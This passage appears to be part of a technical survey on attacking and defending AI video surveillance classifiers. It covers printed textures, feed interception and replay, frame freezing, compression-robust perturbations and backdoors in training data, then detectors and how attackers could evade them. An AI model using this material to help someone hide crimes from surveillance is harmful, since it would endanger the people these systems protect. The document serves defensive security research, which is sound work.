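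The small area is one restriction. U3D can alter every pixel slightly, while TARA can alter a few percent of them as much as it likes. Movement is another. When the researchers trained a texture at a fixed position in the centre of the picture, its average success on the kitchen videos was 6.6%, compared with 41.1% for full TARA. They also separated the effect of new footage from the effect of new movement, using V-JEPA 2 and 74 clips for each combination:

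| | Movement used in training | New movement |
|---|---|---|
| Footage used in training | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| New footage | 43.2% | 28.8% |

New footage alone made little difference, but new movement reduced the attack's success by 9 to 14 percentage points. An attacker who knows the camera's position and the route a person will take therefore has an advantage. If a surveillance camera is fixed, the attacker can know its position in advance.

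In simulated tests, changes in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression had little effect on the attack, but strong blur made it less successful. That matters for a ceiling camera several metres away, which would show a small disc with few details. Most Something-Something V2 videos, by contrast, show hands and objects at close range. The homography also assumes a flat surface, but a texture on clothing would bend.

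Under the robbery rule described earlier, an attack must make 11 of 30 outputs wrong to hide a robbery. A texture that changed 28.2% of outputs would change 8 or 9 of the 30 on average, so the alarm would usually sound. But the attack tends to succeed or fail on clips of the same event together, so it could still hide some robberies completely.

### Interception and replay

*RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways an attacker can reach the video before it gets to the classifier, without changing the scene. The attacker can intercept it between the camera and the server, a connection that many surveillance systems leave unencrypted, or use malicious software that arrives with an update. Either method would let the attacker add the universal perturbations described earlier.

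With the same access, the attacker can replace the live feed with a recording, which requires no knowledge of the model. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, 2019) describes such looping attacks, in which the operator sees an ordinary scene while someone trespasses or steals. The classifier can label every replayed clip correctly and still miss the crime, so accuracy on altered video does not help. Replay works best on scenes that are not supposed to change, such as an empty corridor at night. *SurFi* detected replay by comparing the video with the disturbances that people's movements cause in Wi-Fi signals, with an accuracy of up to 98.8% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

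### Dropped and frozen frames

Disrupting a wireless connection requires less access than reading or replacing the video, since the attacker only has to be within radio range. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) tested this on a consumer security camera. They limited its bandwidth in one test and forced it off the Wi-Fi network in another. The video slowed down, lost resolution or froze. When the connection returned, the video played at high speed until it caught up.

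The researchers then imitated these effects in two public datasets of surveillance video, Avenue and ShanghaiTech. They tested three anomaly detectors, which score how unusual a scene is instead of naming the action. Each simulated attack lasted 500 frames, or about 17 seconds. The video ran slowly for the first third, froze for the next sixth and ran fast for the second half.

| Anomaly detector | Dataset | AUC without attack | AUC with attack |
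|---|---|---|---|
| FFPN | Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| FFPN | ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| MNAD | Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 |
| MOVAD | Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 |

An AUC of 0.55 is barely better than chance. FFPN and MNAD predict each frame and treat a poor match with the real frame as a sign of something unusual. Slow, fast and low-resolution video all made the match worse, which would cause false alarms. Freezing the picture improved the match, because an unchanging frame is easy to predict. In one Avenue video, the researchers extended the freeze to cover an unusual event, and the detector's score did not reflect the event. To hide a crime this way, an attacker would have to time the disruption to coincide with it.

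A subtler version, which requires access to the video itself, repeats frames so briefly that people do not notice. Repeating one frame in every ten lowered FFPN's AUC from 0.85 to 0.81, and repeating two lowered it to 0.795.

Mumcu and colleagues did not test action classifiers, but freezing or speeding up the video would probably affect them too, because a frozen clip contains no movement and a speeded-up one fits more of an action into the same number of frames. A monitor like TfL's, which reports how many frames per second arrive, could detect the freeze. Identifying the cause would be harder, because an ordinary Wi-Fi fault looks the same as an attack.

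### Noise that survives compression

Perturbations added before the camera's encoder must also survive compression. Video encoders usually store the first frame of each group as a complete picture and the others as differences from neighbouring frames. They also save space by rounding away fine detail, which often includes faint perturbations.

RoVISQ is an attack on learned compression, which uses neural networks to compress video. Developers train the encoder to keep R + λD low, where R is the number of bits it uses, D is the difference between the original and decoded pictures, and a smaller λ means stronger compression. RoVISQ looks for a perturbation that disrupts this balance and also makes the classifier mislabel the decoded video. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255. For live video, RoVISQ uses a universal perturbation that works at several compression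 strengths and from any starting frame.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of videos from UCF-101 and Jester. The live version had success rates of up to 85.4% and 87.5%. The table compares success rates on Jester when the attacker did not know the classifier. RoVISQ's rate is given as a range because the researchers tried two substitute classifiers for each target.

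| Target | U3D, strongest compression | U3D, weakest compression | RoVISQ, strongest compression | RoVISQ, weakest compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPN | 7.4% | 36.1% | 71.3–73.2% | 81.5–82.4% |
| SlowFast | 10.2% | 60.2% | 73.2–74.1% | 81.5–82.4% |
| I3D | 6.5% | 48.1% | 70.4–72.2% | 80.6–83.3% |

U3D's success rates here are far below the 80% to 93% that Xie and colleagues reported in their main experiment. In their streaming test, U3D still succeeded in most trials after re-encoding, so the outcome probably depends on how strongly the system compresses the video. Success rates measured on uncompressed video may therefore be too high for a real camera system. An attacker who alters the frames after the server has decoded them avoids the effect of compression, but needs deeper access to the system.

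Chang and colleagues used learned compression in all their classifier tests, while ordinary cameras generally use conventional standards such as H.264 and H.265. It is still unknown whether the attack on the label survives compression with these standards. In a separate test, the version designed to waste bandwidth increased the data needed by 65.2% with H.264 and 78.4% with H.265, but random noise also increased it by 45.9% and 62.1%. The extra data could reveal the attack to someone who monitors network traffic.

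### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a classifier learns from manipulated training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training videos and changes their labels to a target action. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label but classifies other videos normally, so it passes a buyer's accuracy test. Anyone who can put the trigger in the model's input can then make it report the target action.

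*Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this on I3D with UCF-101. The researchers assumed that the buyer had hired the attacker to train the model, which gives the attacker full control of the data. The attacker manipulated 10% of the training videos. As triggers, the researchers tried a patch and faults that occur in ordinary video. The last column gives the share of test videos from other classes that the model assigned to the target class when the trigger was present.

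| Trigger | Accuracy on normal videos | Given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 93.95% | – |
| Small patch | 93.95% | 99.63% |
| Picture lagging by two frames | 92.94% | 97.20% |
| Compression glitches | 94.26% | 99.87% |
| Motion blur | 93.97% | 99.92% |

If lag triggered a backdoor with the target label "walking", an attacker might disrupt the network so that the system labelled a fight as "walking". But ordinary faults would also trigger the backdoor, and staff might notice that the system reports "walking" whenever the connection is poor. A rare patch would be less likely to expose the backdoor by triggering it accidentally.

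Standard defenses against backdoors did poorly. One sorts videos by the activity they produce inside the network. It found about a third of the videos with a patch and none with lag or blur, while wrongly discarding 13% to 14% of normal videos. Another removes parts of the network that are inactive on normal videos. In tests on a different dataset, it ruined the model's accuracy before it removed the backdoor. Adding a separately trained sound classifier and combining its scores with the video model's helped more. When only the video part had a backdoor, the attack's success rate fell to between 63% and 75%. This defense needs sound, which many surveillance cameras don't record.

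An attacker who contributes data but doesn't train the model has to get past anyone who inspects the data, and wrong labels are an obvious clue. An early study, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), avoids them by adding the trigger only to videos that show the target action. It also adds noise that obscures the action's usual features, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead hides the trigger by spreading a faint pattern across all the frames. Methods that inspect single frames can miss the pattern because it exists only in the sequence. This attack still changes the labels, and the study manipulated 20% of the training videos in each class. Anyone who later uses the trigger also needs access to the video feed, since nobody can act it out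 in front of a camera.

*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on skeleton data in which the trigger is a movement people can act out, such as bending sideways while doing something else. The researchers inserted the movement into training recordings by altering the joint angles, and varied its size and duration because people never move in exactly the same way. They then filmed real people with a depth camera. With 2% of the training data manipulated, bending sideways produced the target label 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Nodding, a smaller movement, worked 50% to 80% of the time. With 1% manipulated, the rate for bending fell to between 66% and 83%.

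These physical success rates are about three times as high as TARA's, probably because TARA has to find a pattern that fools a finished model, whereas a backdoor attacker trains the model to respond to a pattern of their choice. However, the backdoor attacker needs access to the training data, and someone who bends sideways for an innocent reason could expose the backdoor.

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) points out that an attacker can release a public foundation model that already contains a backdoor, without touching the victim's own data. *BadDreamer* (2026) gives evidence that such a backdoor can carry over to a new task. The researchers put one into a model that predicts driving video, froze that model and trained a driving component on top of it using only clean data. The backdoor's trigger still disrupted the driving component, and did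 so more reliably when it appeared in all four input frames than in only some of them. The test used a driving system, but action recognition developers also build on public models, so checking their own training videos would not be enough.

### What signed video can prove

Cryptographic signatures can expose tampering on the network. The camera stores a secret key in protected memory. For each group of frames, it computes a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the video changes. It then uses the key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. A valid signature shows that the video came from a device with the secret key and has not changed since the device signed it.

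Changing one pixel by one step breaks the signature just as surely as replacing the whole scene, and the check requires no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. It also produces hardly any false positives on unusual scenes, unlike a detector that looks for suspicious patterns. But resizing or re-encoding the video breaks the signature too, so the receiver has to check the camera's original stream before processing it. The check cannot detect changes that an attacker makes to the frames afterwards.

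Preventing replay requires an extra step, because old footage carries a genuine signature. The camera has to sign the time or a running count along with the frames, and the receiver has to reject anything out of date or out of order. The receiver can also use the count to detect missing frames.

| Attack | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Perturbation added between camera and server | Fails |
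| Replayed footage | Fails only if the signature covers a time or count |
| Frames dropped on the network | Shows a gap, but cannot restore the video |
| Resolution lowered by the camera on a poor connection | Passes |
| Malicious software in the camera, acting before signing | Passes |
| Flickering light or printed texture | Passes |
| Backdoor triggered by a body movement | Passes |

The flickering light and the printed texture pass the signature check because the signature proves where the video came from, and the video is genuine. The camera accurately recorded altered light that fell on the room and a printed disc that was on the object. A video of someone bending sideways to trigger a backdoor passes for the same reason.

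A supplier can also sign the classifier's file, which would reveal whether someone had replaced it after release. However, the signature would still be valid if the supplier had trained the classifier on manipulated data that gave it a backdoor.

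## Checks that compare a model's outputs over time

Signatures cannot expose an attack that starts in the scene or the training data, so a detector has to look for signs of it in the video or the classifier's outputs. Li and colleagues suggested comparing the labels of consecutive frames, and of consecutive clips, and raising an alarm when the label suddenly changes. Running followed by kicking a ball is plausible, for example, but kicking a ball followed by applying make-up is not.

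Comparing a model's outputs across frames has a weakness, because the software has to recognize an action from a still picture. This often works on UCF-101, but a still from Jester may not show whether a hand is moving left or right. Comparing whole clips avoids this problem, but people's actions also change from one clip to the next, so the outputs can differ even without an attack.

### One real change and one attacked clip

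Suppose a video shows a care home resident walking to a chair and sitting down. The video is split into clips that do not overlap, and an attacker disturbs the fourth. The last column gives half the sum of the absolute differences between each clip's scores and the previous clip's.

| Clip | What happens | Walking | Sitting | Waving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
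| 2 | Sitting | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Sitting | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Sitting, attacked | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Sitting | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector raises an alarm at clips 2, 4 and 5. With a threshold of 0.6, it raises one only at clip 2, when the resident sits down. Any threshold low enough to detect the attack also flags the real action, because the real action changes the scores more.

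A better rule flags a clip only if its label differs from those of both neighbours. Here it flags only clip 4, after waiting about half a second for clip 5. But it misses an attack that gives two clips in a row the same wrong label, and it flags ordinary mistakes. Even at 3.9%, the lower of the two error rates given earlier for C3D on unaltered UCF-101 clips, about 11,700 of the 324,000 clips a camera produces each day would have isolated wrong labels if errors occurred at random. Errors on overlapping clips tend to occur together, so the real number would be lower, but probably still too high for an operator.

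An attack that hides an event can remove a label change rather than add one. If a class-selective perturbation makes the system label a fall as walking, the output stays "walking" throughout, and a label-change alarm does not go off.

### Labelling each frame on its own

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) applies the two-neighbour rule to single frames. The method cuts the links between frames in a recurrent network trained on UCF-101, so that each frame's label depends only on its own content. Neighbouring frames of normal video look almost the same and usually get the same label. A perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the network's layers, so similar frames can get different labels.

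The detector computes an exception index:

α = (number of frames whose label differs from both neighbours) / (total number of frames)

An index below 0.175 means the video is clean, one from 0.175 up to 0.3 means an attacker altered some frames, and one of 0.3 or more means they altered every frame. In a 40-frame video, the two thresholds correspond to 7 and 12 exceptional frames. The labels A, A, B, A, A contain one exception, but A, A, B, B, A, A contain none, because a wrong label that lasts two or more frames does not count.

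At the lower threshold, the detector flagged 88% of attacked videos, and 68% of the videos it flagged were attacked. Jia and colleagues describe a test with 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos. With that mix, the detector would also have flagged about 414 clean videos, a false positive rate of 83%. The mix was probably different, because the results at an even lower threshold would require more false positives than there were clean videos. With equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the rate would be 41%, still far too high for a live alarm.

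False flags do less harm in their system because a flag triggers a repair instead of an alert. If only some frames seem altered, the software rebuilds them from patches of neighbouring frames. This raised accuracy on such videos from 31% to 64%, and lowered accuracy on clean videos only from 78% to 76%. It didn't help when every frame was altered, because the neighbouring frames were altered too. For those videos, they used a network that compresses and restores each frame, which raised accuracy from 59% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean videos by 8 percentage points.

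### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares a frame with a prediction of it made using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between two frames.

1. The software estimates the flow from an earlier frame to the frame under test.
2. It moves the earlier frame's pixels along the flow, which produces a pseudo frame. If a hand moved three pixels to the right, its pixels move three to the right.
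3. It adds a little random error to the flow, which makes the pseudo frame harder for an attacker to predict.
4. It runs the model on both the real frame and the pseudo frame, and compares the outputs.

Both frames show the same scene, so a normal model should give similar outputs for them. A perturbation designed for the real frame is missing from the pseudo frame. If the attacker also altered the earlier frame, the flow moves that frame's noise out of position.

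For action recognition, the software replaces every frame of the video with a pseudo frame and compares the two sets of scores. If p is a score for the real video and q is the corresponding score for the pseudo video, the inconsistency is:

½ × Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

If a model that recognizes two actions scores the real video (0.90, 0.10) and the pseudo video (0.85, 0.15), the inconsistency is about 0.01. If it instead scores the pseudo video (0.30, 0.70), the inconsistency is 0.91.

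Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT detects over 95% of adversarial frames and takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. In a video running at 30 frames per second, a 0.03-second check is just fast enough to cover every frame. If each check took 0.4 seconds, the software could check only one frame in 12, and a C3D system with a stride of 8 would start another clip before the check finished.

The evidence is thinner for action recognition than for other tasks. Many of the near-perfect results are for models that outline objects, locate them or estimate people's poses. For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues tested one attack, developed by Wei and colleagues, which perturbs a few frames. Stronger perturbations also made attacks harder to detect on some tasks. For object detection, the AUC fell from 0.98 when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255 to 0.84 when it could change by up to 32.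 Comparing the frame with five earlier frames instead of one raised the AUC at 32 steps to 0.95.

### Subtracting the neighbouring frames

Optical flow takes time to compute, so *PAT* (Thakur and Li, 2022) replaces it with simple arithmetic. For each frame, the software averages the frames before and after it, then subtracts the frame itself to get a "transition frame". Anything that stays still or changes at a constant rate cancels out, while noise that differs between frames remains. The table shows this for one pixel that brightens steadily.

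| Change added by the attacker | Pixel in three consecutive frames | Transition value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 104, 108 | 0 |
| +5 in the middle frame | 100, 109, 108 | −5 |
| +5, −5, +5 | 105, 99, 113 | 10 |
| +5 in every frame | 105, 109, 113 | 0 |

Moving edges also produce nonzero transition values. If a sleeve's edge passes over a pixel and the pixel's value goes from 100 to 200 and stays there, the transition value is −50. A small neural network therefore has to learn to distinguish motion from noise. Thakur and Li trained it without real attacks, by adding random noise of varying strength to clean transition frames.

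On UCF-101, the network classified about 84% of frames correctly under both a few-frame attack and Li and colleagues' moving noise pattern. When Thakur and Li gave it ordinary frames instead of transition frames, its accuracy was only 51% to 52%, little better than guessing. Training with a single fixed noise strength instead of varying it lowered accuracy on Li and colleagues' attack from 83% to 65%.

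PAT classifies a video as attacked if it flags at least three frames. It detected 92.9% of UCF-101 videos with the few-frame attack and 88.3% with the noise pattern. On Jester, detection of the few-frame attack fell to 80.7%. The AUC for both attacks together on UCF-101 was 0.942, and a check took 0.01 seconds on average. Thakur and Li compare this AUC with 77% for Jia and colleagues' method, but that figure appears to be the method's best F1 score, which combines the share of attacked videos caught with the share of flags that were right. Because an F1 score and an AUC measure different things, the comparison is little help in judging which detector is better.

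The three-frame rule needs a very accurate network to work on live video. If the network wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames, independently of each other, about 32% of clean 40-frame videos would have three or more flags. If it wrongly flagged 1%, the share would drop to 0.75%.

*AD$^2$* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving cars in which a transformer compares consecutive camera frames and classifies them as normal or as one of three known attacks. The detector learns from examples of those attacks, whereas PAT trains only on artificial noise.

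### Shuffling the frames

Another way to test a label is to change the order of the frames and run the classifier again. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with *Just One Moment*, found that classifiers often recognize an action with its frames out of order. The tests used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four models all classified correctly. When each video was replaced with one of its frames repeated throughout, the models still classified 62% to 69% of them correctly. A single frame of a horse and rider is enough to suggest horse riding. Recognizing a video of someone eating chips depended more on motion because the only other clues were a hand and a plain wall, and shuffling its frames often changed the label.

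Perturbations depend much more on frame order. The researchers attacked the videos using 30 gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, which reduced the models' accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. When they repeated a single attacked frame throughout the clip, accuracy rose to between 46% and 61%, even though every frame still carried adversarial noise. Each frame's noise worked mainly at its original position, which fits the low correlations between positions that Li and colleagues measured.

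The shuffling moves short runs of frames over short distances. In one setting, the software fills positions 10 to 12 of the new clip with three consecutive frames that start anywhere from frame 6 to frame 14, except at frame 10. It makes ten shuffled copies, runs the model on all of them and combines the scores.

The researchers designed this as a defence that outputs a corrected label, and Plinskiy and colleagues cite it in VCR-Bench. A detector could use the same ten copies and flag any clip whose label changes after shuffling. The published accuracies are enough to estimate how well this would work. All the clean videos were labelled correctly at first, so any that were mislabelled after shuffling would be false positives. Any attacked video that had fooled the model but returned to its correct label after shuffling would count as detected.

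| Model | False positive rate | Fooled videos detected, at least |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 2.3% | 94% |
| SlowFast | 4.1% | 89% |
| ir-CSN | 11.9% | 68% |
| X3D | 9.2% | 36% |

The detection rates are minimums because a change from one wrong label to another would also raise a flag. Detection probably works poorly on X3D because the model treats nearby frames similarly, so the noise still works after a short shift. Even I3D's false-positive rate of 2.3% would mean about 7,500 false flags a day from a camera that produces 324,000 clips a day. The system would also have to run the classifier 11 times per clip.

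False positives would probably be more common for actions that depend on the direction of motion. Shuffling can make sitting down look like standing up, or a fall look like someone getting off the floor. Hwang and colleagues tested this with artificial videos in which only the direction of motion identified the class. When they shuffled all eight frames, accuracy fell to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

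### Perturbations that stay consistent over time

These checks all compare a video with itself, so an attacker can avoid them by making the manipulation consistent across frames. The simplest way is to add the same image to every frame, as in Li and colleagues' single-image attack.

If such an image gives every frame or clip the same wrong label, a label-change alarm can detect at most the moment when the attack starts. The image cancels out exactly in a transition frame, as in the last row of the pixel table. PAT caught most videos with Li and colleagues' moving pattern, but almost no trace of the single-image version would reach its network. Shuffling does not help either, because every frame carries the same noise. However, a fixed image succeeds less often than noise that can vary between frames. It fooled the four models in the shuffling study on 72% to 92% of videos, compared with 92%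 to 99.7% for the varying noise.

AdvIT is harder to evade with noise that stays fixed on the screen, because AdvIT shifts the noise along with whatever moves in the scene. The random error in the optical flow also displaces the noise slightly where nothing moves.

U3D, the attack that adds smooth computer-generated textures, evades AdvIT more effectively. Xie and colleagues tested it on 100 videos each from UCF-101 and UCF-Crime, with pixel changes limited to the usual 8 steps out of 255. AdvIT compared five randomly chosen frames per video with pseudo frames, each made from the three preceding frames, and flagged the video if the average inconsistency was 1 or more. It detected 10% to 12% of videos with the Perlin texture and 17% to 22% with the Gabor texture, at a false positive rate of 2% to 5%. The table gives the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

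| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF-Crime | I3D, UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3D, Perlin version | 0.542 | 0.564 | 0.612 | 0.556 |
| U3D, Gabor version | 0.567 | 0.553 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| Li and colleagues' cyclic perturbation | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| V-BAD | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Heuristic attack | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.998 |

AdvIT performed close to chance on U3D, so a different threshold would not have helped. Xie and colleagues attribute this to U3D's texture, which changes gradually over time, unlike noise made for particular frames. That may not be the whole reason, because AdvIT caught a version of Li and colleagues' cyclic pattern for UCF-101 almost every time, even though that pattern also changed little between frames. U3D's smoothness within each frame may matter as well, since shifting a smooth texture by a pixel barely changes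 it, while the same shift can ruin fine-grained noise.

Even a detector trained on U3D textures found only 45% to 57% of them, with 4% to 8% false positives. Xie and colleagues considered the detector too slow for live video. AdvIT and shuffling also did poorly in a later comparison of detectors.

By contrast, Lu and colleagues designed TVA to make neighbouring frames inconsistent, which should make it easier to detect with checks that compare outputs over time. But an attacker who expected such a check could leave out the part that creates the inconsistency without weakening the attack much.

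Xie and colleagues suggest comparing the picture with a stored image of the background, since most surveillance cameras do not move. If staff recorded that image before the attack began, a steady perturbation would show up as a difference. A change in the light or a moved chair would also show up, and the detector would have to tell these apart from the attack.

### Comparing the stream with clean footage

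*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses an outside reference, but compares the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. It uses a two-sample test to check whether a set of suspect examples could have come from the same source as a set of clean ones.

USAD measures two differences between the sets. The first is how widely the features spread out. For each set, it computes

V = (average similarity of an example to itself) − (average similarity of two different examples)

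and then squares the difference between the two values of V. Each example's similarity to itself is 1. If two clean examples have an average similarity of 0.7 and two suspect ones have 0.5, then V is 0.3 and 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.04. For the second measure, the software adds random noise to each example many times and records how its features vary. Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise has more effect.

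The software then uses a permutation test to check whether the combined difference is large enough to raise a flag. It mixes the two sets, splits them at random and measures the difference again. With 99 random splits and a false alarm limit of 5%, it raises a flag only if at most four splits give a difference at least as large as the original. The detector doesn't need to be trained on a particular attack.

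Most of Zhou and colleagues' experiments use still images, but they also ran a small video test. They applied Wei and colleagues' few-frame attack to 65 UCF-101 videos of two actions, archery and applying eye make-up. They took 40 frames from each attacked video and compared them with 40 clean frames of the same action. USAD detected 81.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. If they ran 65 clean comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

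The mathematical limit on false alarms assumes that the examples in each set are independent. Forty consecutive frames of video are nearly identical, so the limit does not strictly apply to them. The reference set must also represent the conditions in which the system runs. In a test on a newer collection of similar, unaltered images, the two measures flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches, above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

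An attack on only one or two frames could also go unnoticed. In tests on batches of 50 images, USAD detected 65% of batches with five altered images, 15% of those with two and 5% of those with one. The 5% rate is no better than its false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of altered examples requires about four times as many examples for equally reliable detection. A longer window would provide more examples, but would delay the alarm and include more ordinary changes in the scene.

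Speed is less of an obstacle. A full test on 50 images took 0.13 seconds with small images and 0.77 seconds with larger ones, while 40 frames of live video last 1.33 seconds. The detector needs the classifier's internal features, so in practice the supplier would have to build it into the product.

Finding a clean reference would be harder. The owner of a fixed camera could record one at installation, before anyone could tamper with the feed, but it would have to cover day and night, busy and quiet periods, and changes to the room. Using the last few minutes of live video would keep the reference up to date, but a perturbation that ran continuously would appear in both the reference and the video being checked.

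In the video test, the researchers knew which action each video showed and chose a matching reference. A live system has only the classifier's label, which may be wrong. If it compares an attacked video of a fall, labelled "walking", with clean footage of walking, the mismatch may reveal the attack, but an ordinary classification error could produce the same mismatch. A reference built from general footage of a care home corridor would contain many people walking and perhaps no falls. A real fall might then differ enough from the reference to trigger the manipulation detector, and staff could doubt a correct fall alert.

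## Checks that compare the label with the rest of the scene

Someone overseeing a baseball game would notice if the software labelled hitting a ball as applying make-up, even if the label never changed from clip to clip. To automate this comparison, Li and colleagues suggest using a second classifier to identify objects in individual frames and checking whether they fit the reported action, as a football fits kicking. Checks for consistency over time tend to miss a fixed image that gives every clip the same wrong label, but this check could catch it.

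The check can only work if the true action and the wrong label involve different objects. Li and colleagues' attack led the model to confuse "apply lipstick" and "apply eye makeup", which involve much the same objects. In a care home corridor, a resident may walk past or fall with no other object in view, so the check could not tell the two actions apart.

### Objects that do not belong together

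Later tests of this idea used still photos and attacks on object detectors. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes SCEME, which checks the output of Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN is a network that proposes regions of a picture and then names the object in each one. SCEME links each region to all the others and to the whole picture. It then builds a context profile for each region, a list of numbers that combines the region's appearance with the influence of its surroundings.

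SCEME has a separate autoencoder for each type of object, trained on the usual profiles of that type. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Suppose an attack makes Faster R-CNN mistake a stop sign next to a zebra crossing for a speed limit sign. SCEME then passes the sign's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which rebuilds it poorly, partly because speed limit signs rarely stand next to a zebra crossing. SCEME flags the large error.

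SCEME detected mislabelled objects with an AUC of 0.938 on PASCAL VOC and 0.959 on COCO, two standard photo collections. A version that used only the regions' appearance reached 0.866 and 0.901, so the surroundings helped, but much of the performance came from appearance. In a test with 1,000 attacked stop signs, SCEME caught 54% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 74% at 1%. These rates are per region, so if a frame had 50 regions and errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false flag in about 5% of unaltered frames.

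SCEME needs access to the internals of Faster R-CNN. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only an object detector's output. The system, SCENE-BERT, turns a picture into a "sentence" that lists each object and its position on a grid of nine squares. A language model trained on such sentences hides one object at a time and predicts it from the others. The picture's consistency score is the lowest confidence the model gives any reported object. If a bus, a traffic light and a boat get 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, the score is 0.01, and the boat is the likely error.

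The table gives the AUC for attacks on Faster R-CNN.

| Effect of the attack | SCEME, PASCAL VOC | SCENE-BERT, PASCAL VOC | SCENE-BERT, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object gets the wrong name | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| An object disappears | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| A false object appears | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

SCENE-BERT was barely better than chance at noticing a missing object in COCO. COCO pictures contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, and a busy scene still looks normal with one object fewer. An attack that hides an intruder from an object detector would also be harder to notice in a busy scene. Yin and colleagues left out pictures with a single object because they give the language model nothing to compare, as would a picture of a lone person in an empty corridor.

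SCENE-BERT also missed wrong labels that suited the scene, such as "car" for a bus. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors are likely to do less harm, since a self-driving car would avoid either vehicle. That argument does not apply in a care home, where falling and sitting down both suit the scene but only a fall requires help. An attacker can also deliberately choose wrong labels that suit the scene. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *ADC* and evaded SCEME's check in more than 80% of attempts in most of their tests.

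### Comparing the classifier with CLIP

VLAD applies the idea to actions without listing objects. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, use CLIP, the model that compares images with sentences, to judge which actions suit the picture. VLAD works in four steps:

1. The action classifier produces its usual scores, p, one for each action.
2. CLIP compares 32 frames, spread evenly over the video, with the name of each action. VLAD averages the similarities over the frames.
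3. A softmax turns the averages into a second set of scores, q.
4. VLAD measures how far p and q differ, and flags the video if the difference is above a threshold.

The measure is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

α = ½ × [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)], where D(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

D is 0 when the two sets of scores are identical. Its value depends on which set comes first, so VLAD averages the results from both orders. The formula is equivalent to the one AdvIT uses to compare real and predicted frames.

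Suppose a resident falls, and CLIP's scores for fall, sit and walk are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Without an attack, the classifier's scores are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The two divergences are 0.12 and 0.17, and α is about 0.14. An attack then changes the classifier's scores to (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) but not CLIP's. The divergences rise to 1.83 and 2.45, and α rises to about 2.14. Any threshold between 0.14 and 2.14 would separate the two cases.

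VLAD sets the threshold by computing α for a set of unaltered videos and taking a percentile of the results. With 1,000 videos and the 99th percentile, the threshold is the 990th lowest value, so VLAD would flag about 1% of similar clean videos. VLAD needs no attack examples and no training of either model. But the clean videos must resemble what the camera will record, or the actual false positive rate will differ from the chosen one.

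### Ignoring the classifier's doubts

Some attacks change the label but give the new one a low score. In successful flickering-light attacks on a network called CSN, the wrong label's score averaged only 0.06, which can still be the highest of 400 scores. Such an output may differ little from CLIP's scores.

A second version of the detector, VLAD-2, therefore replaces the classifier's scores with 1 for the reported action and 0 for all others. Mumcu and Yilmaz call the original version VLAD-1.

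D(q‖p) divides by p, so these zeros make it infinite whenever CLIP gives the same action a score above 0. Every video would then get an infinite α, whether or not it had been attacked. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not explain in their paper how they handle this. The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small number and reduce the 1 slightly, so that the scores still add up to 1. The table uses 0.001 and the same CLIP scores as before.

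| Classifier's scores (fall, sit, walk) | Reported action | VLAD-1 | VLAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | Fall | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | Walk | 2.14 | 3.85 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | Walk | 0.40 | 3.85 |

The last row shows an attack that barely succeeds. VLAD-1 scores it a little higher than the clean clip, while VLAD-2 scores it much like the confident error.

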